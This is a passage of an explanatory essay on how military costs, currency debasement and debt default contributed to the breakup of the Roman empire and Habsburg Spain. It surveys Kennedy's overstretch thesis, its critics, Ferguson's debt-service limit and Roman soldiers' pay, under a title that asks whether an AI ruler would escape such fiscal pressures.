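# Military costs, currency debasement and default in the breakup of empires, and whether an AI ruler would escape them

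## How an empire pays for itself

An empire is a large state whose central government rules territories that once had rulers of their own. Holding them takes soldiers, and in both the Roman empire and Habsburg Spain the armed forces were the largest expense. Roman emperors in the third century AD and Habsburg kings in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fought wars that cost more than they could collect in taxes. The emperors covered the difference mainly by putting less silver into their coins, while the kings borrowed and several times stopped paying their bankers. Both empires later lost provinces for good, and historians disagree about how much the shortage of money was to blame.

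A state is in a fiscal squeeze when its unavoidable spending exceeds what it can raise. The historian Paul Kennedy used the term "imperial overstretch" for a slower condition, in which a state's commitments have outgrown the economy that must pay for them. In both conditions, the state has to pay its soldiers with money taken from people's harvests. Would an AI ruler with automated production and unpaid machine soldiers escape the squeeze?

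### The budget as an identity

Whatever a government spends in a year has to come from somewhere. For a pre-industrial empire the sources and uses of money fit on one line:

revenue + new borrowing + seigniorage = military spending + other spending + debt service

The line is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself. It is useful because a change in one term requires a change in at least one other. If the army costs 30 more this year, the other terms must change by a combined 30, and a historian can ask which ones did. The line stays exact if spending from a stored reserve counts as the ruler borrowing from himself, and unpaid wages count as loans from the soldiers, whether or not they agreed.

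Revenue is what a ruler collects without promising to repay it. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, taxed provincial land and produce, goods crossing customs posts, inheritances and the sale of slaves, according to Archaeology's *Filling the Coffers*. People paid some taxes in coin, which officials could send to any frontier. They paid others in kind, such as wheat from Egypt and North Africa, part of which went free to more than 200,000 people in the city of Rome. Grain is heavy and spoils, so it is hard to use far from where farmers pay it unless ships can carry it.

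The Roman Empire seldom spent its money where it raised it. Hopkins (1980), in *Taxes and Trade in the Roman Empire (200 B.C.–A.D. 400)*, divided the empire of the first two centuries AD into zones. Rich inner provinces such as Spain, southern Gaul, Syria and Egypt paid more in taxes than the government spent in them. The frontier provinces, where the armies were stationed, and the capital, where the court lived, consumed more than they paid. Jongman (2017) points out in *Afterword*, his commentary on a reprint of the article, that for much of Roman history Italy escaped most of the taxes that the provinces paid.

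Mines and plunder made up the rest. The silver mines at New Carthage in Spain, where 40,000 men worked in the second century BC, brought the Roman state 25,000 drachmae a day, or roughly 35 tonnes of silver a year. Seventeen centuries later the Spanish Crown took a fifth of the silver shipped from the Americas. By 1596 this tax supplied a quarter of royal revenue, according to *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (Drelichman and Voth, 2010), which reconstructs the royal accounts from archival loan contracts. For a short time, plunder brings in more than mines. Roman armies took the savings of generations from conquered towns and temples, but they could take those savings only once. An empire that stops expanding therefore has to live on its taxes.

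Seigniorage is the issuer's gain when a coin's face value exceeds the cost of its metal and minting. A ruler can increase it by debasement, which means putting less precious metal in a coin while keeping its face value. Debt service is interest plus repayment. "Other spending" covers the court, officials, buildings and free grain. It was small in Castile, the dominant Spanish kingdom, where Drelichman and Voth put it at 7 to 10 percent of revenue under Philip II.

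Rome and Castile used different parts of the budget identity. Hopkins knew of no case in which the Roman state borrowed from private persons. Early in Vespasian's reign the senate voted to accept a loan of 60 million sesterces (a sesterce was a quarter of a denarius, the standard silver coin), but nobody took it up. Hopkins connected this with the decline of the private companies that had once bid for the right to collect taxes, since no other institution could offer private wealth to the state in an emergency. Without loans or debt service, Rome's budget reduces to revenue plus seigniorage on one side and army and other spending on the other. Drelichman and Voth's budget for Philip II includes borrowing but leaves out seigniorage. His successors turned to copper money as well as borrowing.

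### Slow income, sudden wars

No Roman budget survives, so Hopkins estimated one from what the population needed to survive. He took 54 million people, allowed each the equivalent of 250 kg of wheat a year as bare subsistence, assumed that farmers kept back a quarter of the crop for seed, and priced the result at about 8.2 billion sesterces. A tax of one tenth on that would yield some 824 million. An army of 300,000 men cost, by his estimate, more than 400 million. The army's share of about half is partly an assumption, because Hopkins chose the tax rate arbitrarily and kept the total near 800 million because several ancient writers describe the army as the biggest item of state spending. The calculation is better evidence that the government was probably taking well under a tenth of what its subjects produced, since real output must have exceeded bare subsistence.

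Emperors who were short of money could not simply take more, because they had very few officials to collect it. Hopkins counted about 150 senior administrators in the provinces of the second century, one for every 350,000 to 400,000 inhabitants; southern China in the twelfth century had 4,000 for a population of similar size. Roman governors therefore left collection to town councillors and landowners, who decided who paid what and could push the load onto poorer neighbours. These men also lived on rents, which came out of the same limited surplus as taxes, so an emperor who raised taxes threatened his collectors' income. As far as Hopkins could tell, emperors of the first two centuries raised the general rate of tax once or not at all.

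The ideal of a good king also discouraged rulers from seeking more revenue. *Tributary empires and the New Fiscal Sociology*, a comparative essay, cites a Roman document of AD 222 that praises an emperor for putting things right "not by searches for revenue, but by economy alone". New rulers who wanted to be seen as good forgave taxes.

Castile's kings faced a more formal obstacle, because the Cortes, an assembly of cities, had to approve the main taxes. These taxes brought in 43 percent of Crown revenue between 1555 and 1596. Many tax payments were fixed sums, so their real value fell as prices rose through the century unless the Cortes agreed to an increase. In 1574 Philip II asked the assembly to triple the sales taxes. It stalled, and by the time the two sides agreed in 1575 to double them, he had already stopped paying his short-term debts.

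Military spending can rise before an assembly approves new taxes. According to Drelichman and Voth, Castile's military spending averaged 3.0 million ducats a year in 1575–1584 and 7.0 million in 1585–1596. Revenue grew fast for the time, but only from 7.9 to 9.6 million. The Armada that Philip sent against England in 1588 cost about ten million. Drelichman and Voth call this roughly two years' revenue, but by their own average for the period it is closer to one. The Crown then spent a similar sum replacing the ships.

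### A gap of 20

An imaginary empire collects 100 a year, spends 70 on its army and 20 on everything else, owes nothing, and puts the remaining 10 into a reserve. Then a second frontier war adds 30 a year to the cost of the army, which raises spending to 120 and leaves a shortfall of 20. A reserve of 60 would cover the shortfall for three years. After that, the ruler has four ways to find the missing 20, and can combine them.

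Raising taxes by a fifth closes the gap by making people pay for the war while it is going on. It is slow, for the reasons above, and the extra 20 is a heavier burden than it looks, because it comes out of what peasants have left after food, seed and rent. The burden falls on them and their landlords, and a ruler who is afraid of losing his throne may not care much about the damage. *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome* (Monson, 2007) examines a model of this kind, in which unstable times lead rulers to discount the future and tax more predatorily.

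A ruler can debase the coinage without an assembly's approval or a new assessment of anyone's land. The mint melts down 100 coins and strikes 120 from the same silver, and the soldiers get their pay. Once sellers notice and raise their prices, the cost falls on anyone who holds the coins or is owed a fixed sum in them, including the soldiers. The ruler bears it too, a year later, when his taxes are paid in the debased coin. Hopkins read the repeated Roman debasements as a way of avoiding a tax increase, and doubted that emperors and their advisers saw the consequences.

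Borrowing postpones the cost. Suppose lenders charge 10 percent and the ruler borrows the interest as well. After four years of war he owes about 93, and the peacetime surplus of 10 just covers the interest. A fifth year of war, with nothing else changed, raises the debt to 122 and the interest to above 12, so the budget no longer balances even in peace.

He can then default, which means failing to pay a debt as agreed. In Spain this usually meant that the king suspended payments and then negotiated a settlement. Bankers who expect a default charge for it beforehand, so they don't necessarily bear the loss. Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Serial Defaults, Serial Profits*, calculated that Philip II's lenders made more in normal years than they lost in his defaults, so that short-term lending worked as a sort of insurance for the king. If so, Castilian taxpayers had been paying for this insurance.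 The same bankers usually wrote protection against debasement into their short-term contracts, which made it harder for the king to borrow and debase at once.

Cutting commitments means making peace, disbanding troops or leaving the second frontier. The saving from leaving depends on how much revenue the abandoned land provided. If the province behind that frontier paid 5, revenue drops to 95, spending returns to 90, and the ruler is solvent again. If it paid 15, revenue drops to 85 against spending of 90, a smaller gap than before but a permanent one unless he also reduces the old army. On Hopkins's map of the Roman empire, giving up a frontier district could relieve the budget, while losing Egypt would wreck it. The Netherlands, Spain's hardest case, lay between these extremes. Philip II spent 77 million ducats between 1566 and 1596 on the army fighting rebels there, over half of all his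 military spending, but its provinces were among the richest in Europe. People in an abandoned province also lose whatever protection the army gave them.

### Breakup, decline and a change of rulers

Breakup is the lasting loss of territories to independent rulers. People also often use "the fall of an empire" to mean relative decline, in which neighbours grow richer or stronger while the empire's borders stay the same, or a change of rulers, in which a general or a new dynasty takes over the same territory. Even a good explanation of why a dynasty fell may not help explain why provinces leave.

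The political scientist Motyl argues in *Imperial Ends* that the structure of empires produces decay, which makes it easier for them to lose territory piece by piece. In his account, most major empires lost territory this way, but a few, including the Soviet Union, collapsed suddenly, and some that collapsed came back. China is the usual example of an empire that came back. Scheidel, in *Rome and China*, describes the Han and Roman empires as about the same size, each with some 4 million square kilometres and more than 60 million people. Han China broke apart in the third century AD, but later dynasties reunited it, while no one ever reunited the Roman west. Scheidel (2007), in *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, treats this difference as a separate problem. Even if money troubles helped to bring down the Han, they would not explain why China was reunited and the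 Roman west was not.

Deciding whether a break is "lasting" also takes judgement. A province that rebels and returns after fifteen years has not broken away in this sense, though nobody at the time could have known it would return.

### Rome and Habsburg Spain in outline

Augustus ruled from 27 BC to AD 14 and left a standing army of roughly 300,000 men. The next two centuries were fairly stable, with repeated but mostly modest debasements. In 235 mutinous soldiers killed the emperor Severus Alexander. More than twenty emperors ruled between then and 284, while Persians and Goths raided deep into the empire. One separate government formed in Gaul and Britain, and another in Syria and Egypt. Aurelian had retaken both territories by 274, though he permanently gave up Dacia, in modern Romania. Diocletian took power in 284. He and later Constantine restored central control and relied far more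 on taxes in kind.

The empire therefore mostly went through violent changes of ruler and a temporary breakup between 235 and 284. The lasting breakup came later. Separate emperors ruled east and west from 395, and Africa, Spain and Gaul passed to independent kings during the fifth century. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, but the eastern half survived for another thousand years.

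Philip II, king from 1556, ruled Spain, much of Italy, the Low Countries and Spanish America, and from 1580 also Portugal and its overseas empire. He defaulted on his debts in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. The Netherlands rose in full revolt after 1567, and the northern provinces never returned to Spanish rule. Philip III (1598–1621) agreed a twelve-year truce with them, but the war resumed under Philip IV (1621–1665). In 1640 both Catalonia and Portugal rebelled. Philip IV recovered Catalonia, recognised Dutch independence in 1648, and died still trying to regain Portugal, which Spain gave up in 1668. Spain kept most of its American territories until the nineteenth century, long after France had replaced it as the strongest power in Europe.

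## The imperial overstretch thesis

Paul Kennedy set out to explain declines like Spain's in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), a history that starts around 1500. In a chapter near the end, he applied the phrase "imperial overstretch" to the United States, when Americans were worrying about budget deficits and Japanese competition. Most of the argument since then has therefore been about American decline rather than whether Kennedy was right about empires.

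### From growth to overstretch

*Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies* (1988), an otherwise hostile review by the economist Walt Rostow, fairly summarizes the book's general claims. In his summary, a state's power depends on its economic strength, and in the long run its rank follows its position in the world economy. Its armies and territory change later than its economy, whether it is rising or declining.

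The delay matters most when a state is declining. A state that grows faster than its neighbours can afford more soldiers, and it uses them to acquire colonies, allies and bases, each for a reason that seems good at the time. Then other countries learn to produce the same goods and grow faster. The state keeps its commitments because giving up any one of them looks dangerous. In 1985 the United States had 520,000 members of its armed forces abroad. Kennedy pointed out that its obligations were about as large as they had been 25 years earlier, when its shares of world output, manufacturing and military spending were much bigger.

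Challengers appear at about this point, and the leading power spends more on arms to keep them off. If the money comes out of investment, the economy grows more slowly. Taxes rise, people quarrel over what remains, and the next challenge is harder to meet. The leading power feels exposed everywhere if it spends little on arms, but heavy spending may make it safer for a few years and weaker later. Weapons also become more expensive. By Kennedy's account, American spending on new aircraft rose by more than 75 percent between Carter's presidency and Reagan's first term, but the number of planes bought rose by only 9 percent.

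Kennedy's definition of overstretch is looser than the argument around it. He called the United States overstretched because it could not defend all its interests at once. Probably no great power has ever been able to do that, and Kennedy thought the United States was unlikely to have to, or to have to fight without allies. Overstretch can explain something only if it means that the gap between commitments and strength is growing, and that paying for the commitments makes it grow faster.

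### A claim about shares

By decline, Kennedy meant a falling share of the world's wealth and power, which can happen while a country gets richer every year. He guessed that the size, population and resources of the British Isles would "naturally" give them a share of 3 or 4 percent, and at their height they had perhaps 25 percent. He put the natural share of the United States at 16 to 18 percent, and its actual share in 1945, when war had ruined its competitors, at 40 percent or more. Nobody can measure a natural share, so these numbers are illustrations.

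A simple calculation separates the effect of military spending on a leader's share from that of a rival's faster growth. Suppose the leader's economy is twice the size of its rival's and grows at 2 percent a year, while the rival's grows at 4. The rival catches up after about 36 years, by which time the leader has doubled its own output. Suppose also that the leader spends 7 percent of output on arms and the rival 2 percent, that the extra 5 points all came out of investment, and that this investment would have earned 10 percent a year. Without the extra arms, the leader would have grown at 2.5 percent, and the rival would have needed about 48 years to catch up. The extra arms therefore bring the overtaking forward by about 12 years, or about 5 if half the money came out of consumption instead. On these assumptions, the rival would overtake the leader even without the extra arms, because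 it grows faster.

If Kennedy is right, a leading power with a heavier military burden than its rivals should lose ground faster than their catching up alone would explain. Strong evidence against him would be a leader that carried such a burden for several generations and kept its share of world output, or one that cut its burden early and declined just as fast. His broader claim that no society stays permanently ahead of all the others is almost certainly true, but it is a weak prediction because he gave no date.

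Kennedy also distinguished relative decline from breakup. He thought the United States too large to shrink into obscurity as Spain and the Netherlands had, and "presumably too homogeneous" to disintegrate like the Roman and Austro-Hungarian empires. Homogeneity is separate from overstretch, so even Kennedy had to explain breakup by how far an empire's peoples feel they belong together, as well as by money.

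### Gilpin's rising costs and Tainter's falling returns

Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, had published a similar theory six years earlier in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that a state expands until the expected cost of gaining more territory or influence equals the expected return. That balance does not last, because the cost of holding the state's position tends to rise faster than the economy that pays for it. Rivals copy its weapons and methods, so staying ahead becomes more expensive. At home, private consumption and public services take a growing share of output, leaving less for defence and investment. The state can find more revenue or give up commitments, but Gilpin thought that a great war had usually resolved the mismatch between costs and resources.

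*The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), by the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, explains a different event, a rapid loss of complexity that leaves a society with fewer officials, specialists and layers of government. Societies add these to solve problems, but later additions take more resources and help less than early ones. Eventually a society needs heavy spending just to maintain itself and has no reserves for an invasion or a run of bad harvests. Rome was one of Tainter's main cases, since emperors had to keep defending its provinces after the plunder ran out. He argued that a simpler society had become a better deal for many of their subjects.

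The three accounts differ most clearly in the case of an empire without rivals. It could not suffer relative decline in Kennedy's sense, because no other power would be growing. Gilpin's costs would rise more slowly, since no one would be copying its weapons, although consumption could still use up part of its budget. Tainter's mechanism would operate unchanged. He held that a society can collapse completely only where it has no strong neighbours, because a strong neighbour would take over a failing state first.

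The remedies differ too. In Kennedy's account, an overstretched power can partly recover by cutting its commitments and investing the savings. In Gilpin's, a leading state may cut its army and still decline if its citizens consume the savings. Tainter would expect cuts to help only if the problems the soldiers and officials handled had gone away or could be solved more cheaply.

### The critics and what happened next

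Kennedy's chapter on the United States annoyed American officials. Gaston Sigur, an assistant secretary of state, told an audience in Tokyo that American policy was "responsible outreach", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Upset by Book Saying U.S. Is Courting Decline*. In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (1988), the political scientist Samuel Huntington counted the mood of 1988 as the fifth wave of "declinism" since the 1950s. Patrick Porter's *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (2015) recounts that Huntington and the political scientist Joseph Nye pointed to the poor record of such predictions. They also argued that defence spending need not drain the economy, and that the United States led willing allies instead of exploiting conquered land. The poor record is a fairly weak objection, because four false alarms in thirty years are little evidence against a process that Kennedy measured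 in generations.

Rostow's better objection was that Kennedy had mixed up two kinds of great power. Habsburg Spain, Napoleonic France and Hitler's Germany tried to dominate their regions, which provoked nationalist resistance and coalitions that made each further step more expensive. Britain in Europe, and later the United States, mostly tried to stop anyone else from dominating, and a state that does this usually finds allies. Britain's relative decline came from the spread of industry to other countries, which no change in its foreign policy would have prevented. On this view, a power's costs depend on how many people it tries to rule against their will. Rostow was generous to the United States in describing its war in Vietnam as part of a balance-of-power policy, but his distinction helps explain why holding the Netherlands cost Philip II so much.

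Rostow also argued that most of the countries gaining on the United States were its allies or shared its interests, so their growth didn't add to the threats it faced. Kennedy had conceded something like this when he noted that the Soviet Union's potential opponents together had far greater resources than the Soviet side.

Nye listed the ways in which the United States differed from Britain around 1900. Kennedy replied in The New York Review of Books (1989) that Edwardian Britons had made the same kind of list to prove that they were not like Spain. Most of its items were true, he wrote, but Britain still faced more competition than it had forty years before. He added that British budgets of that period were in surplus except for a few years around the Boer War, and that the government was steadily paying off its debt. Britain was losing its lead and worrying about the reach of its navy while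 its finances were in good order, so a state can be overstretched without being in a fiscal squeeze.

Before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Kennedy had said that its problems were probably far worse than America's and that its arms burden was weakening its economy. Michael Cox's LSE retrospective, *For over 30 years, Paul Kennedy's The Rise and Fall* (2023), quotes a Norwegian historian's verdict that events there fitted the theory "almost perfectly". They fit the part about military burdens fairly well. But Porter notes that Kennedy did not foresee how quickly the end would come, and slow relative decline poorly describes a state that vanished within a few years. Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, observed that Russia kept declining after it had shed its empire and its foreign wars. If military costs had been the main problem, Russia should have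 recovered somewhat, although the disorder of the 1990s makes it an imperfect test.

Japan is a clearer case. In early 1989 Kennedy put its output at $3.25 trillion, against $4.8 trillion for the United States, and said its economy always grew 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points faster than the American one. At those rates Japan would have caught up between 2005 and 2015. Instead it fell into a decade-long slump in the early 1990s and never caught up. Its very low military spending had left money free for investment, as Kennedy said, but did not protect it from a bad investment boom.

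Meanwhile, according to Nau, the American economy grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1989 and 3.6 percent from 1992 to 1999. The budget also went into surplus. Kennedy had repeated a warning that the national debt might reach about $13 trillion by 2000, though he noted that lower interest rates would reduce the figure. The debt that year was below $6 trillion.

Nau's explanation was that Kennedy had treated growth as something that happens to countries, and so could not allow for governments that reform. He credited Reagan's policies, and argued that military spending had bankrupted the Soviet Union without harming the United States. The evidence is more mixed than he suggested. Growth in the 1980s followed a deep recession, when economies usually bounce back. The surplus of the 1990s came partly from lower defence spending after the Cold War, which Kennedy could have cited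 as an example of his own advice. Nau also thought in 2001 that China was stalling, but it went on to become the world's second-largest economy, roughly as Kennedy had led his readers to expect.

Kennedy's defenders have mostly defended the milder parts of the book. History News Network's *Decline of a Great Power?* (2010) dismissed the forecasts about Japan and Russia as minor speculation but kept the warning against wars that a country cannot afford, which it applied to Iraq and Afghanistan. Porter judged Kennedy "wrong on many things, but right on the main point", by which he meant the gradual erosion of an unusually large lead. Cox notes that Kennedy never said the United States would implode.

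This defence is fair to what Kennedy wrote, but it makes his thesis much weaker. Almost any theory of economic growth implies that a country with 40 percent of the world's output in 1945 would have a smaller share once Europe and Japan had rebuilt. Kennedy's distinctive claim was that military spending speeds up this decline, and US experience since 1987 hardly tests that claim because the country's military burden fell for much of the period.

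### Military spending and growth

Kennedy admitted that the evidence on defence spending and growth "does not point simply in one direction". He compared the United States of the 1980s with its own past and with its rivals. It had done well while spending about 10 percent of its output on defence under Eisenhower and 9 percent under President Kennedy, but its share of world production was then about twice as large as in the 1980s. In that decade it was spending about 7 percent, and its main commercial rivals were spending far less. He expected a country that put most of its scientists and engineers into weapons to lose markets to countries that put theirs into cars and electronics.

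Rostow answered with counterexamples. American military spending fell from 13.2 percent of output at the peak of the Korean War to just under 5 percent in 1979, yet the economy did poorly in the 1970s. Britain's military burden also fell in the years up to 1978 while its economy got worse. Taiwan had a heavier burden than the United States and grew much faster, and South Korea's position was similar.

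These cases show that other things matter more than the defence budget, at least over ten or twenty years, but not that the budget is harmless. Taiwan's output per head was only a fifth of America's, and poor countries copying established techniques can grow very fast despite a large army. Nobody knows how fast Taiwan would have grown with a small one.

Economists have compared many countries to test whether military spending slows growth. Emile Benoit found in the 1970s that, among 44 developing countries between 1950 and 1965, those with heavier defence burdens tended to grow faster, which surprised him. Later researchers pointed out that some of those countries were receiving large amounts of foreign aid, and that a country may spend more on arms because it is growing. In 2013, J. Paul Dunne and Nan Tian surveyed almost 170 studies, whose results conflicted. The newer studies, which had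 more data from after the Cold War, more often found that military spending slowed growth.

The effect of military spending on growth is hard to estimate because, as in the calculation above, it depends on what the money would otherwise have bought. If a government pays for tanks by taxing luxuries, growth barely changes, but if it takes the money from roads, schools or factories, growth suffers. Countries also choose their military budgets in response to threats, and a threat from a neighbour can discourage investment by itself. The evidence supports a modest version of Kennedy's mechanism, in which military spending is one of several things that slow growth, but not the idea that it decides which power prevails.

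Neither side's evidence applies easily to Rome. A pre-industrial economy grew slowly if at all, so there was less growth for military spending to slow. The damage would have come more directly, through taxes that left farmers without enough seed or animals.

### When interest costs more than the army

In *Ferguson's Law* (2025), the historian Niall Ferguson proposes that any great power that spends more on debt service than on defence risks ceasing to be a great power. He credits a vaguer version of this rule to the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who warned in 1767 that ministers would go on borrowing as long as they could pay the interest, and leave the consequences to a later age.

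The mechanism depends on which bills a government can put off. It has promised the interest to its lenders, while it decides on military spending afresh every year. When interest rises, the army is one of the easiest things to cut. Rivals notice the cuts and become bolder. Meanwhile the debt may grow by itself. If the interest rate is above the growth rate of the economy, then each year

change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary surplus

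where the debt ratio is debt as a share of output and the primary surplus is revenue minus all spending except payments on debt, also as a share of output. A country that owes a full year's output, pays 4 percent and grows at 2 percent needs a primary surplus of about 2 percent of output merely to keep its debt ratio where it is. If it runs no surplus, the ratio rises by about 2 points in the first year, and a little faster each year after that.

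Kennedy and Ferguson are often cited together, but Kennedy argues that military spending crowds out investment, while Ferguson argues that debt crowds out military spending. A government that follows Kennedy's advice and cuts its army moves closer to Ferguson's limit, the point where debt service exceeds military spending, unless it uses the savings to pay off debt.

Ferguson defines the limit inconsistently. In his abstract, a state crosses it when interest alone exceeds defence spending, but in the text he also counts repayments of principal. Modern treasuries constantly repay old bonds by selling new ones, so if repayments counted, a solvent country with many short-term bonds could be over the limit every year. His American figures use interest alone, which is the more sensible definition.

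His earliest case is Spain, which he thinks may have been the first great power to cross the limit, between 1575 and 1583. Philip II's empire grew in those years, as he took over Portugal in 1580. Ferguson accepts that the crossing was brief and that the real crisis came in the next century. Interest on the Crown's long-term bonds absorbed 52 percent of Castilian revenue in 1667 and 87 percent in 1687. By 1667, however, Spain had already lost the northern Netherlands and all but lost Portugal. Ferguson also cites an estimate that military spending averaged 75 percent of the Crown's outlays between 1556 and 1659. If that estimate counts all the interest, debt service averaged at most 25 percent of outlays in the century when those provinces broke away. It may leave out interest that tax collectors paid straight to bondholders, in which case Spain could have been over the limit earlier. Either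 way, his figures don't establish that the crossing came before the losses.

The Dutch Republic spent more on its armed forces than on interest from 1575 to 1713, and less only in the peaceful years from 1714 to 1729. Its debt grew from 50 million guilders in 1632 to 250 million in 1752, yet by 1747 it could borrow at 2.5 percent, so lenders can't have feared a default. Ferguson plausibly attributes its retreat to wealthy citizens coming to prefer a safe income from government bonds to the risks of war and trade. A state may spend more on interest than on its armed forces because its voters choose peace or because its treasury is empty, and those are different situations.

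Bourbon France had an actual fiscal crisis. It ran a deficit in all but nine years from 1610 to 1800, and its inability to manage its debts helped to bring on the revolution of 1789. The revolution removed the king, but France remained a great power and controlled most of western Europe twenty years later. Britain had also borrowed heavily for its wars with France. In the decades after 1815, interest on its debt cost more than its army and navy together, yet it had the strongest navy in the world. Ferguson allows for such cases when he says that a very complete victory can let a state cut its forces drastically. This exception covers some of the most successful powers in modern history, which suggests that the danger is having enemies a state can't afford to fight, whatever its ratio of interest to military spending.

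Ferguson picked states that carried heavy debts for a long time, so we cannot use his sample to estimate how often lightly indebted powers decline. The Soviet Union, for example, spent far more on its armed forces than on its debts and still broke up. Ferguson calls the limit a useful indicator that cannot identify the forces at work, but he also calls it a "covering law", a philosopher's term for a general law that explains particular events. His evidence supports only the first description.

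The United States crossed the limit in 2024, when net interest was 3.1 percent of output and defence was 3.0 percent, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited by Ferguson. The Hoover Institution's *Ferguson's Law* (2026) reported in February 2026 that interest was still larger and called this a first since 1934, but Ferguson's own paper records a brief crossing in the first quarter of 1998, when interest ran at $368.3 billion and defence at $356.6 billion. The United States then had no serious military rival, and its budget was moving into surplus. An earlier crossing came in the 1920s, when the country's power was still growing. Fortune (2026) describes the present crossing as the first sustained case in recent memory, which makes it a better test of the thesis than either of the earlier ones.

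US interest payments have overtaken defence spending mainly because defence spending fell. Between 1962 and 1989, interest averaged 1.8 percent of output and defence 6.4 percent. Interest has since risen by 1.3 points, while defence has fallen by 3.4. If defence had stayed at its Cold War share of output, interest today would still be less than half of it. Americans chose to make much of the cut in defence after the Soviet Union collapsed.

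The projections are worse than the present figures. Ferguson calculates from the Budget Office's projections that interest will reach 4.9 percent of output in 2049 and defence will fall to 2.5 percent. The defence figure assumes that the armed forces keep getting 48 percent of the money Congress votes on each year, a share Congress could change. The interest figure is harder to change, because much of it will be owed on existing debt, and lowering it would take higher taxes, lower spending, or lower interest rates than forecast.

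## Soldiers' pay and soldiers' loyalty

Ferguson's argument assumes that a government short of money can cut its army. Modern governments can, because dismissed soldiers usually go home. A Roman emperor who spent less on his soldiers put himself in danger, because the same men guarded him.

Military pay buys force and obedience. Force means enough trained and equipped men to win a battle or hold a fort. Obedience means that these men use their force as the ruler wishes and do not turn it on him. The price of force depends mainly on what recruits could earn elsewhere and on the cost of food and weapons. The price of obedience depends on what soldiers could gain by disobeying, such as a rival's gift or a city to plunder. A new legion gives an emperor more force but also some 5,000 more men to keep content, while a cash gift to soldiers he already has adds no force.

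When pay is late, a ruler has to offer soldiers more to keep them loyal. Suppose a soldier earns 300 denarii a year, has ten years left to serve, and expects a discharge bonus of 3,000 denarii, the sum that Tastes of History, a popular history site, gives for legionaries from Augustus onwards. Staying loyal is then worth 6,000 denarii to him. A general offers him another 3,000 to join a revolt, so he would receive 9,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. He gains by joining only if he thinks the chance of success is above two thirds. If he stops believing that the present emperor will ever pay the bonus, but trusts the general to pay it, he gains by joining at any chance above one third.

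### What the Roman army cost

Historians estimate the cost of the Roman army by multiplying the number of men in each branch by a rate of pay, then adding officers, fleets, the guard in Rome and discharge bonuses. In *Money and Government in the Roman Empire* (1994), Richard Duncan-Jones estimated the cost at about 670 million sesterces a year around AD 150, roughly three quarters of the budget as he reconstructed it. Hopkins's figure of more than 400 million is lower partly because he assumed a smaller army.

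The least certain item is the pay of the auxiliaries, who were recruited mostly from non-citizens and made up about half the army. Speidel (2014), in *Roman army pay scales revisited*, lists reconstructions ranging from a third to five sixths of a legionary's pay. If there were 200,000 of them and a legionary earned 1,200 sesterces a year, the auxiliaries' pay would cost the treasury 80 million sesterces a year at the lowest ratio and 200 million at the highest.

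Literary sources give a reliable pay figure only for the ordinary legionary of the first century. All other figures come from papyri and one wooden tablet, and most of these documents omit the soldier's rank or unit. The tablet, found at Vindonissa in Switzerland, is a receipt from AD 38 for an instalment of 75 denarii paid to a cavalryman in an auxiliary cohort. Speidel built a complete pay scale around it in 1992. Two years later Richard Alston replied that the documents could not support exact rates, and suggested that auxiliary and legionary infantry earned the same, which would raise the 200 million to 240 million. Yann Le Bohec, in *La solde des soldats de l'armée romaine* (2009), relied on ancient writers instead of the documents. Speidel's strongest evidence against Alston is a speech of AD 128 in which the emperor Hadrian told his troops that horsemen in the cohorts earned less than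 those in the separate cavalry regiments. The speech shows that pay depended on a man's unit, but not what the infantry earned.

The army is commonly estimated to have taken about 70 percent of government spending in the mid-Severan period, around AD 215. That figure relies on a guess about the government's other spending as well as one about the army's cost. With an army cost of 670 million, the share was 74 percent if other spending was 230 million, but 63 percent if it was 400 million.

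Historians can check these totals against one figure from the senator Cassius Dio, who wrote that the emperor Caracalla's pay rise cost 70 million denarii, or 280 million sesterces, a year. If Caracalla raised pay by half, as the historian Herodian reports, the wage bill went from 560 million to 840 million sesterces. But if the army already cost 670 million in 150, and Septimius Severus later doubled pay, the bill before Caracalla's rise should have been above a billion. Perhaps much of the 670 million was not basic pay, or Severus raised pay by less than double, or Dio counted only part of the army.

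### A legionary's pay, from Augustus to Maximinus

Augustus paid a legionary 225 denarii a year in three instalments, due on the first of January, May and September. The army deducted the cost of food and clothing before paying the men. Domitian added a fourth instalment in AD 84.

| Emperor | Approximate date of rise | Higher reconstruction (denarii a year) | Lower reconstruction (denarii a year) |
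|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus | (starting rate) | 225 | 225 |
| Domitian | 84 | 300 | 300 |
| Septimius Severus | 197 | 600 | 500 |
| Caracalla | 212 | 900 | 750 |
| Maximinus Thrax | 235 | 1,800 | 1,500 |

Estimates differ for Severus because ancient writers mention his pay rise but not its size. The last two rows apply Herodian's statements that Caracalla raised pay by half and that Maximinus doubled it. The higher series comes from the encyclopaedia *Der Neue Pauly*, as summarised by a contributor to a Roman army forum in *Annual Pay* (2006). StrategyPage's *Short Rounds* also has Severus doubling pay. Tastes of History gives 500 for Severus, while some historians put his rate as low as 450. Imperium Romanum, another popular site, adds a rise to 375 under Commodus, who reigned shortly before Severus.

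Severus's pay rise may have done little more than catch up with prices. Egyptian papyri suggest that prices in Egypt roughly doubled in the later second century, when pay had not changed for about a hundred years. On the higher reconstruction of his pay rates, his soldiers could buy as much as Domitian's had, and on the lower one they could buy a sixth less. Recruits had to live on their pay, so he may have needed the rise to keep attracting them.

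Caracalla and Maximinus had less justification for raising soldiers' pay. Egyptian prices seem to have changed little between about 200 and 270, although Egypt had its own coinage and is an imperfect guide to the rest of the empire. Soldiers' pay tripled between about 200 and 235 on either reconstruction. Caracalla announced his pay rise just after murdering his brother and co-emperor Geta, when he needed the soldiers to accept the murder.

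Macrinus, who took power after an officer killed Caracalla in 217, struggled to reverse Caracalla's pay rise. He let serving soldiers keep most of their privileges but offered new recruits only the rates Severus had paid. Serving soldiers could guess that their own pay might be cut next. Dio counted the policy among the reasons for Macrinus's overthrow a year later, and the next emperor, Elagabalus, almost certainly restored the higher pay.

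### Gifts on taking power

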